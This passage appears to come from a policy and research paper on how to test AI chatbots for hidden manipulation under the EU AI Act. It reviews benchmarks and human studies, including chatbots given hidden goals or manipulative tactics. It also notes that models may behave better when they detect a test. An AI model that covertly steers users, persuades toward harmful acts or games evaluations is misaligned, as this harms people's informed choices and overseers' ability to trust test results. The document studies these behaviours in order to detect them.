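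The researchers could not vary the order of the conversations, because nobody can become unaware again. They therefore don't attribute differences between the earlier and later conversations to awareness, since people may also have been tired or used to the chatbot by then. Their main comparison, between conversations with and without sensing before participants knew about it, can show whether a hidden technique works, but not whether it works because it is hidden.

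*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) avoids the problem of order by using separate groups. Participants talk to a manipulative chatbot, and some of them see notices beside its messages that they can open to learn about its tactics and hidden incentives. The researchers then compare how far the groups' beliefs move. The group with notices is a proper disclosure arm, but because the notices cover both tactics and incentives, the comparison can't show which information made a difference.

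Researchers could separate the effect of not knowing a chatbot's motive from the effect of not knowing its method. They could tell one group of borrowers only that the chatbot favours its owner's loan, and tell a second group that it does this by attaching caveats to every bank loan. If fewer people in the second group took the owner's loan, the steering would have worked on the first group partly because they didn't know the method, even though they knew the motive.

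## What do current manipulation tests for models measure?

A manipulation test can measure what a model writes, how the writing changes people's beliefs or choices, or whether people are aware of the influence. Most tests that evaluators run on models measure only the writing, because that is inexpensive. A program sends the prompts and another language model scores the answers. A few measure effects on people. None of the tests below has a sound measure of awareness, although the subliminal category in Article 5(1)(a) depends on it.

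### Dark patterns in chatbots' answers

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea of dark patterns from websites to chatbots. They wrote example prompts by hand, had language models generate more, and reviewed the results. The final benchmark is a fixed set of 660 test prompts in six categories. They gave every prompt once to each of 14 models. Three of the 14, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, also judged all the answers, including their own.

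| Category | What the judges look for | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | The chatbot changes the meaning of a text it was asked to rephrase or summarise | 79% |
| User retention | It tries to make the user feel that they are friends | 77% |
| Harmful generation | It produces harmful content, such as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | It presents itself as a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | It makes its own company or products seem better | 29% |
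| Sycophancy | It is untruthful in order to reinforce the user's beliefs | 13% |

The average across all categories was 48 per cent. Individual models ranged from 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. The figures also don't measure how often dark patterns occur in ordinary conversations, because the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke them. In a typical user-retention prompt, a lonely person asks the chatbot to be a friend.

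Brand bias is the category most like the loan chatbot's preference for its owner's loan. Its prompts include questions such as which chatbot is best. The judges found brand bias in 64 per cent of GPT-4's answers and 1 per cent of Mistral 7B's. Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products", but the answers alone can't show that the preference was designed, because a model could have picked it up from training text that happened to mention ChatGPT more than its rivals. The researchers also couldn't test the private system prompts of commercial chatbots, where a company could most easily put an instruction to favour its own products.

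Three people checked the judges' work on 1,680 answers. Kran and colleagues report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was at least 0.90 for all three judges on harmful generation, but only 0.42 to 0.56 on sneaking and 0.44 to 0.49 on brand bias, the categories users would probably miss most easily. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to polish a letter of complaint may not notice that it has softened the complaint.

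The published agreement figures also imply that people found sneaking in slightly more than half of the checked answers, Claude in about half, Gemini in two-thirds and GPT-4o in three-quarters. The headline rate of 79 per cent is therefore probably too high by human standards. The model judges may also have favoured some models, since Gemini found less brand bias in the answers of Google's models than Claude and GPT-4o did.

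Other benchmarks use longer conversations. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) mention DeceptionBench, which also examines the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and OpenDeception, which simulates conversations between models. They argue that no such benchmark can show whether manipulation succeeds, because that depends on how a person reacts.

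### Attempts to persuade on harmful topics

Some researchers deliberately ignore whether persuasion succeeds. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, argue that an attempt that fails on one person may work on someone more vulnerable. Their Attempt to Persuade Eval works as follows:

1. A system prompt tells the model to persuade the user of a statement, for example that the user should join a terrorist group.
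2. A second model plays a user who disagrees, with a belief in the statement of at most 20 out of 100.
3. The two exchange messages for three rounds.
4. A third model decides whether each message was an attempt to persuade. A separate check identifies refusals.

The 600 topics range from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories, undermining human control over AI, and serious crimes. Exposing people to arguments for murder or human trafficking in such an experiment would be unethical, but here the users are simulated.

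All the models argued for the harmless statements. GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of 100 seriously harmful topics, yet it refused every time a user asked directly for help with the same acts. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion on about 30 per cent of these topics, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused nearly all of them. When the researchers retrained GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, it attempted persuasion in 93 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the type of crime. Newer models may behave differently.

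The test measures whether a model obeys an instruction to persuade. This is useful because the company behind the loan chatbot could write such an instruction. But the test does not measure whether a model steers users without being told to, and Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that covert persuasion needs other tests.

Their definition of an attempt also fits subliminal influence poorly. It covers any content with the "apparent goal" of changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. An open argument for a harmful act counts, even though the user can see what the chatbot is doing. But an answer that leaves out the cheaper loan may not count, because it may have no apparent goal. A model that steers users covertly could therefore score better than one that persuades them openly.

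### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) announced in September that it was adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for handling severe risks from its models. The framework relies on "critical capability levels". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the rules, explains these as levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.

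A model reaches Google DeepMind's new manipulation level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) still called the level exploratory in a March 2026 post. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, lists manipulation as a misuse risk, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

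The word "misuse" suggests a person who sets out to manipulate others with the model. Article 5(1)(a) is wider, because it also covers a chatbot that learned to steer its users without anyone intending it. The threshold also requires a capacity for systematic and substantial change, while the article can apply to a system that distorts the decisions of one small group.

### Google DeepMind's experiments on people

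Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people. The studies covered public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic and rated their view again. They then decided whether to act on it, for example by donating part of their bonus to a charity or spending it on a trial of a food supplement. They learned only afterwards that the charities and supplements were fictitious.

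The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. The first read cards with arguments that favoured one side. The second talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal of promoting one side but was instructed not to deceive anyone. The third talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal and was instructed to use manipulative tactics.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative cues, from efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour. They counted eight cues:

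- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A language model checked every reply from the public policy studies for these cues. The table compares the results with the percentage of people who changed sides, among those who at first leaned against the promoted side. These percentages come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

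| | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot with a hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one cue (public policy) | Not applicable | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Changed sides on public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides on an investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides on a supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the public policy studies, telling the model to use tactics more than tripled the rate of cues but made no significant difference to how many people changed sides. Sabour and colleagues found much the same when they gave a list of psychological tactics to a chatbot with a hidden goal. In health, however, the chatbot with tactics changed significantly more minds than the one without. Counting cues is therefore an unreliable way to predict effects, though the tactics sometimes work.

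People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the user's surroundings. These are only correlations. A chatbot might appeal to guilt because the user is already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain both the appeal and the failure to persuade.

The effects are harder to interpret than the cues. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because people may have changed their minds for good reasons. In the finance studies, for example, the chatbot may have helped people understand the funds better than the cards did. The cards were also one-sided, so the group that read them doesn't show what people would have decided without any slant. A neutral chatbot would have been a better comparison for legal purposes, since it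 would show what people decide after the same kind of conversation without the steering.

Results also varied between countries. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US. None of the three countries is in the EU, so an EU authority would need to be cautious about applying the figures to its own consumers.

The researchers did not ask participants directly about steering. The closest question was how strongly they agreed, on a five-point scale, that the chatbot gave them "a balanced and objective perspective". In the public policy studies, the average was 3.70 for the chatbot with only a hidden goal and 3.50 for the one that also had tactics. Both averages are above the midpoint of 3, although both chatbots were arguing for one side. Participants also rated whether the chatbot's main priority was to help them make the best decision,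 with averages of 3.64 and 3.50 respectively.

These averages suggest that many people missed the bias, but they are weak evidence. Nobody rated an unsteered chatbot, so we don't know what score a balanced one would get. Like "reasonable and balanced" in the writing-assistant experiments, the wording also combines two questions in one. Akbulut and colleagues leave "subliminal techniques" to future work. Asking everyone which side the chatbot had favoured would have taken each participant a few seconds.

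### What the EU Code of Practice requires

A separate part of the EU's AI Act gives the largest AI companies a reason to run tests like these. It requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are risks from these models that can spread widely and affect, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet this duty, though signing the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

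Signatories must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Harmful manipulation is one of them. The others are chemical, biological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. For each risk, the provider must:

1. Describe scenarios in which the model could cause the harm.
2. Test the model with methods that are at least state of the art.
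3. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm is.
4. Define measurable levels of risk, based at least partly on the model's capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached.
5. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, and hold the model back or add safeguards if it isn't.

The tests should examine the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Affordances here are roughly what the model's tools and surroundings allow it to do. The "and/or" appears to let a provider test for manipulation without human participants. The suggested methods include question sets, benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people perform a task, but none specifically tests whether people notice an influence. The European Commission reports that signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. The taskforce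 would be a natural place to agree on a shared test.

This duty under the code applies to models, while the ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies to finished systems and the people who use them. Model providers must still consider how other companies might foreseeably build their models into products. But the firm that supplied the loan chatbot's model could test it thoroughly and find little risk, because the steering comes from instructions that the credit company added later. The credit company has no duties under the code but could still breach the ban.

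A signatory to the code may release a model that could manipulate people if it can justify the remaining risk as acceptable. Article 5(1)(a) has no such exception once its conditions are met. But the code requires tests before anyone has been harmed, and a model can need safeguards even if no company has yet used it to manipulate anyone. A company therefore can't defend itself against a charge under Article 5 by citing a good result under the code, nor does a bad result show that any particular chatbot broke the law.

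### What companies report

Signatories send the AI Office a detailed report on each model. It must describe how they ran and scored the tests and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Companies publish only a summary, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive details. The system cards or model cards that companies release with new models are therefore an incomplete guide to what they have tested.

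Google first published results from its manipulation studies of Gemini 3 Pro in the model card and a separate safety report in late 2025. In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues added figures on how often manipulative cues appeared, along with detailed results by topic and country. Anyone who read only the model card would have learned something about the model's effects on people but not how often it used these cues.

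Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also refer to manipulation or related ideas in public documents. Not all of these documents report tests; the OpenAI one they cite, the Model Spec, sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI has also used two tests that Kowal and colleagues describe, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, in which one model tries to get another to donate money or say a keyword. These tests measure whether the attempt succeeds, but only against a simulated target. A model's willingness to give away imaginary money is a poor guide to what a person in debt would do.

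Models often identify a conversation as a possible test and may then behave better than they would with real users. This weakens the results of all these tests.

### What can a model judge?

Models are good at finding a known tactic in a transcript when the example is clear. Akbulut and colleagues' judge was correct about 95 per cent of the time on examples that experts had selected as clear cases. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human labels only 57 per cent of the time.

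This doesn't necessarily mean the judge was wrong. Experts who reviewed a small sample of the hard cases agreed slightly more with the judge than with the ordinary people who had labelled the cases. But the experts' agreement with the judge was only 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No clear standard exists for such cases, so a more capable judge would not settle them.

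The choice of judge also affects the results. When Kowal and colleagues had five models judge the same GPT-4o conversations on harmful topics, the share of attempts they found ranged from 56 to 65 per cent. The judges are even worse at measuring how strong the persuasion is. Kowal and colleagues told GPT-4o to write at one of 100 levels of persuasive strength, and the judge identified the right level about 2 per cent of the time. A judge like this could not tell a slight tilt towards one loan from a slightly stronger tilt.

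Simulated users add another source of error. Akbulut and colleagues found a cue in 64.5 per cent of replies from the chatbot with tactics when the users were simulated, more than twice the rate with real people. They attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated users behave. They were also free to give the chatbot harsher instructions when no real person was at risk, which may explain part of the gap.

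Even a judge that identified every tactic in a transcript could not show that a reader missed one, because the transcript doesn't record what the reader noticed. The judge also looks for appeals to guilt because its instructions describe them, while a borrower seeking advice has no such instructions. An evaluator could ask the judge to predict whether borrowers would notice these appeals, but would then have to check the predictions against real borrowers' answers.

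Omissions are also hard to detect, because a judge that sees only a friendly, accurate answer about the company's loan may find nothing wrong with it unless the evaluator lists what the answer should contain. The quality of the test then depends largely on that list.

A judge that scores answers one at a time cannot detect steering that appears only across many answers. For example, a chatbot might recommend the company's loan first in 60 per cent of answers instead of 50. A model can still record which loan comes first in each answer, so that the evaluator can compare the totals with those from an unsteered version.

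Recording mistakes make the difference harder to detect. Suppose the judge records the wrong loan in 10 per cent of answers. The 60 per cent then becomes 58 (54 recorded correctly, plus 4 recorded by mistake), while the 50 per cent stays the same. To keep an 80 per cent chance of detecting the steering, the evaluator would need about 610 answers from each version instead of 390. A computer can easily generate the extra answers, but an experiment on what people notice would need hundreds of participants, which helps explain why so few tests include one.

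### Which tests cover awareness?

The table compares the tests by what they measure.

| Test | What the model does | What it does to people | Whether people notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkBench, by Kran and colleagues | Yes, in one answer to each prompt | No | No |
| Attempt to Persuade Eval, by Kowal and colleagues | Yes, when told to persuade | No, the users are simulated | No |
| OpenAI's MakeMePay and MakeMeSay | Yes, by whether it gets its way | No, the target is a model | No |
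| Human studies by Akbulut and colleagues | Yes, through eight cues in the public policy studies | Yes, through beliefs and small decisions | Not directly, only through ratings of the chatbot's balance and priorities |

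## What criteria could an evaluator apply?

Most parts of a test that covers awareness already exist in separate experiments. The six steps below combine them into a proposed test, which no authority has endorsed.

1. Name the feature under test, such as a habit of attaching caveats to competing offers, and build a neutral version of the chatbot that matches it in every other way.
2. Randomly give each user the steered or the neutral chatbot, and measure how much their choices differ.
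3. Test separately whether people noticed the stimulus, the influence attempt, how it works and its effect on them.
4. Before collecting any data, decide how much detection will count as negligible.
5. Tell half the users of each chatbot that it may be steering them, and see whether the steering then has less effect.
6. Assess whether the steering impairs informed decisions and could cause significant harm.

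Most of this comes from earlier work. Salvi and colleagues compared a chatbot that promoted certain books with one that described them neutrally. Bermúdez and colleagues proposed separate checks for each kind of unawareness, then an assessment of distortion and harm. The rules for asking questions and the limit on detection come from research on unconscious perception. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a notice on users of a persuasive chatbot. The main addition here is to give the notice to users of a neutral chatbot too.

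Suppose an evaluator applies the steps to the chatbot that steers debtors towards its owner's loan. Volunteers play a person with €10,000 of debts, ask the chatbot for advice and choose a repayment plan. One plan, the sponsored plan, is the company's own. Volunteers receive a bonus of a few euros, which shrinks if they choose an expensive plan. Each of the four groups has 1,000 people. The table gives invented results for the share who choose the sponsored plan, with 95 per cent margins of error for the effects.

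| | Neutral chatbot | Steered chatbot | Effect of the steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a notice | 38% | 50% | 12 points (±4.3) |
| With a notice | 37% | 41% | 4 points (±4.3) |

### Building a neutral version

If the steering comes from the company's instructions, the evaluator can delete them. If the model learned it in training, the evaluator can swap the names of the plans so that each one takes the sponsor's place equally often, or instruct the model to treat the plans alike.

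Either way, the evaluator should check that the neutral version is neutral before anyone uses it. In the experiment with partisan chatbots, the supposedly neutral one made people from both parties more liberal on some topics. To pass the check, the neutral version should list comparable plans first about equally often over several hundred of its answers, and give them similar numbers of caveats.

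How much of a model's response to change depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator who changes only the caveats can attribute any effect to them, but may miss features that work only in combination. The European Commission recognises that several techniques together can have a compound effect, so it makes sense to test all the features together first, and to test them separately only if the combination changes people's choices.

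A provider might also train its chatbot to pass. A crude way is to make it behave well only when it detects a test, which the Commission lists as an example of a deceptive technique. Evaluators can make this harder by using ordinary accounts and unpublished scenarios, and authorities can compare the results with real conversations. The chatbot should also be unable to detect which group a user is in. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ensured this by never sending that information to the server that ran their chatbot.

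A provider might also innocently remove the features that evaluators are known to look for, and the steering might reappear in others. A chatbot that no longer lists the company's loan first could still attach a warning to every bank loan. Measuring volunteers' choices as well as the chatbot's wording reduces this problem, because effective steering changes those choices whatever form it takes.

### Measuring the change in choices

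In the example, steering without a notice raises the sponsored plan's share by 12 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 8 to 16. The evaluator assigned the chatbots at random, so the only likely explanations for the gap are the steering and chance, and chance would rarely produce one so large. The estimate implies that at least 12 in every 100 people would choose the sponsored plan with the steered chatbot but not with the neutral one.

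An evaluator needs to test the size of the reward in a pilot. In the pilot for the book experiment, almost everyone gave up their book for $2, so Salvi and colleagues offered $1 instead, and about 35 per cent kept the book. Participants could all pick the cheapest plan if the bonus is too large, or choose carelessly if it is too small.

Personalised steering is harder to measure because it may push users in different directions. A chatbot might push anxious users towards a long loan and confident ones towards a short one. Each loan's overall share could stay the same even if the chatbot influenced everyone. Zhong and colleagues make the related point that the most effective subliminal cue varies from person to person.

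The evaluator can deal with this by recording which plan the company's software would push for each user in both groups. For the neutral group, the software would select a plan but not push it. The evaluator then compares how often people in each group choose the plan selected for them. This gives an average effect for the system. Authorities may examine individual cases, but an experiment on groups cannot show what a particular borrower would otherwise have done.

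It can show whether some groups are more susceptible than others, if the evaluator names the groups in advance and recruits enough people from each. For example, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 12-point effect among people with low incomes, the evaluator would need about 265 such people for each chatbot.

A single session also misses slow effects, such as the delayed changes in behaviour that Franklin and colleagues warn about. Evaluators could invite some volunteers back after a month. Until someone does this, a finding of no effect applies only to immediate effects.

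### Asking what people noticed

After each volunteer chooses a plan, the evaluator asks a set of open questions, then a set of specific ones. The open questions come first because asking which plan the chatbot favoured suggests that it favoured one.

| What people may have missed | Open question | Specific question |
|---|---|---|
| The stimulus | What did the chatbot tell you about the plans? | Did it say what a bank would charge? |
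| The influence attempt | What was the chatbot trying to do? | Which plan, if any, did it favour? |
| How the influence works | How did it describe the different plans? | Which plans did it attach warnings to? |
| The effect | Why did you choose your plan? | Would you have chosen it if the chatbot had described every plan in the same way? |

People should be able to reread their conversation while they answer. But rereading may help them spot something they missed at the time, so the evaluator should ask the open questions once before showing them the conversation.

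Users of the neutral chatbot have to answer too, because people report things that weren't there. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 29.5 per cent of participants who had seen no AI label remembered seeing one.

The question about the effect is the weakest because nobody can check an individual's answer. To supplement it, the evaluator can reveal the steering and let people choose again, as in the book experiment, but let them switch to any plan. Some people might keep their first choice to appear consistent, and others might switch because they think the researchers want them to, so users of the neutral chatbot should get the same opportunity.

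A separate group of 1,000 people takes a forced-choice test. Each person reads a conversation with the steered chatbot and a conversation with the neutral chatbot side by side, then picks the one that favours the sponsored plan. Each person judges only one pair, because after the first they would know what to look for in the next. The evaluator draws the conversations at random from those of users who asked for similar advice.

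These readers get more help than real users do, so if they can't find the influence, ordinary users probably can't either. Ordinary users may still miss it when these readers find it. The test could also underestimate users' awareness, because a user who has confided a fear of losing their home may realise that the chatbot is playing on it, while an outside reader sees only sympathy. The forced choice therefore can't replace the questions to users.

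In the example, 53 per cent of readers pick the steered conversation. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.11, with a 90 per cent interval from about 0.01 to 0.20.

### How much detection is negligible?

The evaluator had set a bound of 0.2 before the experiment. The whole interval lies below it, so detection counts as negligible. The interval also lies above zero, so readers did slightly better than chance, but a real ability can still be small enough to count as negligible.

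But this result barely meets the criterion. With 530 correct answers out of 1,000, the upper end of the interval is 0.199. One more correct answer would have raised it to 0.203, and the evaluator could not have called detection negligible.

Choosing 0.2 is a judgement. In this test, it corresponds to 55.6 per cent correct answers, the score expected if about one reader in nine recognised the steering and the rest guessed. No experiment can settle whether a technique that one careful reader in nine can spot is still "beyond a person's consciousness", because that depends on how far the law should protect the other eight.

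Statistics can at least rule out some bounds. In the example, people's choices distinguish the steered chatbot from the neutral one with a d′ of about 0.31. A bound above that would let an evaluator call the steering hidden even if people could detect it as well as their choices revealed it. A very low bound would require many readers. With a bound of 0.1, the test would need about 1,950 to have an 80 per cent chance of passing if everyone were guessing.

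Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment shows that a bound can allow a sizeable change. They decided beforehand that an AI label made no practical difference if it changed the chatbot's influence by less than 3.7 points on a 100-point scale. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points without the label, so a label that removed a quarter of that effect could have counted as making no practical difference. The 90 per cent interval for the label's effect was narrower than the bound, running from about −2 to 2 points.

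The authority should set the bound, not the company, because companies benefit from a low bound, which makes unawareness harder to prove. The authority should also publish the bound before the test, because anyone who already knows that the upper limit is 0.199 can choose 0.2 or 0.19 to get the answer they want. A provider could still make its steering just noticeable enough to exceed the bound without making it less effective, so an evaluator who fails to show that people were unaware should not treat the chatbot as cleared.

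### Does knowing about the steering make a difference?

The questions and the forced choice can show that people missed the steering, but not whether they would have chosen a different plan if they had known about it. The most direct way to test this is to tell some people, chosen at random, about the steering and compare their choices with everyone else's.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this with 1,500 adults in the UK. Each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for the policy, using facts and evidence, and had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The chatbot was the same for everyone, and only the notice differed:

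- With no notice, people moved 12.6 points towards the policy.
- With a prominent label identifying the chatbot as an AI, they moved 13.1 points.
- With the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, they moved 6.3 points.

The label failed even though 97.8 per cent of those who saw it remembered it, probably because it told them something they already knew. At least 98 per cent of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Revealing the instructions halved the effect and made people more aware that someone had tried to persuade them. The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment had no clear effect, perhaps because they identified the promoted books but did not reveal the chatbot's instructions.

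All the participants had heard that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, so many presumably expected some persuasion. If so, learning the details of an influence attempt can matter even to people who already expect one. But the notice revealed the chatbot's position, its method and the instruction to conceal its goal together, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

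It also had no neutral chatbot, which leaves open the important objection that a notice may change people's behaviour by itself. The notice could make them distrust the policy, or the sponsored plan, whatever the chatbot says. The book experiment provides some evidence for this. Listing the sponsored books first had little if any effect on what people chose, yet when those participants learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by 3.2 points.

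This is why the proposal gives the notice to half the users of both chatbots. In the example, steering adds 12 points without the notice and 4 points with it. The difference of 8 points, with a margin of about 6.1, estimates how much of the steering's effect depends on people not knowing about it.

Suppose the notice reduced the sponsored plan's share from 50 to 41 per cent with the steered chatbot and from 38 to 29 per cent with the neutral one. The steering would still add 12 points, so the notice would have put people off the plan without making them any less susceptible to the chatbot. An evaluator who tested only the steered chatbot might credit the notice with protecting people.

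The notice must have the same wording for both chatbots and be true of both. "This chatbot may have instructions to favour one of the plans" meets both conditions, but it is vaguer than quoting the instructions and will probably have less effect. The evaluator could add a fifth group that uses the steered chatbot and sees its real instructions. In every group with a notice, the evaluator should check that people understood it, because if the notice makes no difference, they may have ignored it.

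A notice that works in an experiment may protect people less in daily life, where they see it repeatedly and stop paying attention, or more, because they can leave the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation, so they couldn't measure how many people would have left.

### What each result would support

| Effect on choices | Detection in the forced choice | Steering after the notice | What this supports |
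|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Any | Not relevant | No immediate material distortion |
| Clear | Negligible | Much weaker | A subliminal technique on the broad reading |
| Clear | Negligible | About as strong | Hidden influence that knowledge would not have prevented, so manipulation is the better allegation |
| Clear | Well above the bound | Much weaker | Possibly a subliminal technique, if the users' own answers show that most of them missed it |
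| Clear | Well above the bound | About as strong | Influence that works even when people notice it, so manipulation or open persuasion |

If an interval is too wide to place a result in one of these rows, the evaluator needs to test more people. The invented results barely fall in the second row. The steering clearly changes choices, but its effect could weaken by as little as 2 points after the notice, and detection counts as negligible by a margin of one answer. An authority should want a second experiment before relying on this one.

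On the narrow reading, these results would support nothing, because everyone could see the words.

In the last row, the "noticed but still effective" case, an authority could allege manipulation under recital 29. It would need further evidence, because good arguments also work on people who know someone is trying to persuade them. The 6.3 points that remained in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment could be a response to useful facts. An evaluator could check whether the chatbot's claims were accurate and balanced, and whether people still wanted the same plan after reading the neutral chatbot's advice.

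### Distortion and harm

A change in choices counts as material distortion only if people were appreciably less able to make an informed decision. Franklin and colleagues define an informed decision by four features:

- The person fully understands the options and their consequences.
- The information is accurate and sufficient.
- Nobody is using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The person understands how the AI system may be influencing them.

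The evaluator can't use the absence of such techniques as a test here, because every technique would then be an impairment by definition and the Act's separate condition of impairment would add nothing. The evaluator can test the other features by asking volunteers what their plan costs in total, whether a cheaper one exists and which plan the chatbot favours.

If 70 per cent of users in the neutral group can state the total cost but only 45 per cent in the steered group can, the steering has left people less informed as well as changing their choices. If the figure is 70 per cent in both groups, distortion is harder to establish, though an authority could still argue that steered users were uninformed about the steering itself.

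To estimate harm, an evaluator needs figures from outside the experiment. In the earlier example, the company's loan cost €19,000 more than a bank loan. If real borrowers reacted as the volunteers did, 12 in every 100 would each lose that amount. The average loss would be €2,280 per user, but nobody would lose that amount, so the evaluator should report the number of people affected and the loss to each. Real borrowers might react differently, since they could be more careful or more desperate than volunteers with a few euros at stake.

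The table separates what the experiment can contribute from what the authority still has to decide.

| Legal condition | What the experiment can show | What the authority must decide |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system is on the market or in use | Nothing | Whether the Act covers the system and the company |
| The system deploys a prohibited technique | Whether the slant is consistent, and what people fail to notice | What "subliminal" and "deploys" mean |
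| The technique materially distorts behaviour | How many choices change, and what people understand | Whether the impairment is appreciable, and whether this is lawful persuasion |
| The distortion causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | How many people might be affected | Whether the loss is significant and was foreseeable, and whether the company took adequate precautions |
| A causal link connects technique, decision and harm | The link from technique to decision | The link from decision to harm |

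The steering may not have changed the choices of the other 88 users in 100, so a company could argue that the average user is safe. An authority could reasonably disagree, because applying the average-user standard is a legal judgement that the share of users affected doesn't settle.

### A cheaper first stage

The full experiment needs 5,000 people, which is more than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's 1,500 but only about half as many as Akbulut and colleagues recruited for their nine studies at Google DeepMind. Even with 1,000 people in each of the four main groups, the experiment has only about a 73 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points between the effects with and without the notice. Detecting a difference of 4 points with 80 per cent probability would take about 4,700 people in each group.

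Few companies could afford to repeat this for every feature, language and update. Evaluators could instead proceed in stages:

1. Generate about 600 answers from each version, and have a language model record which plan each answer favours, which caveats it attaches and which facts it leaves out.
2. If the versions differ, give each chatbot to about 265 volunteers and compare their choices.
3. If the choices differ and the potential loss is serious, run the full experiment.

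Evaluators should use the screening stage to decide where to spend money, not to judge which chatbots are safe, because it will miss some techniques. They should therefore also run the second stage on a few randomly chosen chatbots that pass the screening. This would also show how often the screening misses something.

### Research ethics

Researchers can't tell every volunteer about the steering beforehand without invalidating the comparison. They can tell volunteers that the study withholds some details until the end, and that they may then withdraw their data. Afterwards, researchers should explain the steering, show what the neutral chatbot would have said and let people change their choice. An ethics committee with independent members should approve the plan. An internal committee at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, oversaw the work of Akbulut and colleagues.

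Low stakes protect volunteers but make the results less realistic. People in financial trouble are most at risk from a ruinous loan, but researchers should also hesitate to deceive them about debt. Fictional debts and small bonuses are a reasonable compromise. A follow-up after a month creates a similar conflict, because researchers must either wait to tell volunteers about the steering or test people who already know about it. They should wait only if a month of mistaken belief would do no harm, as with an opinion about two fictional phone plans.

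### The Act's research exemption

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing or development done before a system goes on the market or into service. The Commission gives research into how people respond to AI-driven subliminal or deceptive stimuli as an example of permitted work. A university that builds its own steered chatbot and studies volunteers in a mock shop would probably qualify. Other laws, such as data protection law, still apply, and recital 25 requires research to follow recognised ethical and professional standards.

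The exclusion for work before launch does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. A lender could not rely on the exclusion to try out a prohibited technique on its customers. *Article 60* allows some real-world tests of high-risk systems, but "without prejudice to the prohibitions under Article 5". The safeguards for such tests include informed consent, which recital 141 treats as separate from consent to the use of personal data.

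*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that laboratory development and real-world testing often overlap in practice. An online experiment with paid volunteers and fictional loans looks like a simulated environment, but it would look much more like a real-world test if the volunteers could sign a real loan agreement at the end.

Outside evaluators will often want to test a chatbot that is already on the market, where the exclusion for work before launch does not apply. Their own use of the chatbot should still fall outside the ban if the debts are fictional, the stakes are low and everyone learns the truth afterwards, because the experiment is then not reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

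An explicit rule would be safer. A recital in the Digital Omnibus on AI accepts legitimate evaluation of whether systems comply with the new ban on generating child sexual abuse material, but it does not mention evaluations of manipulation.
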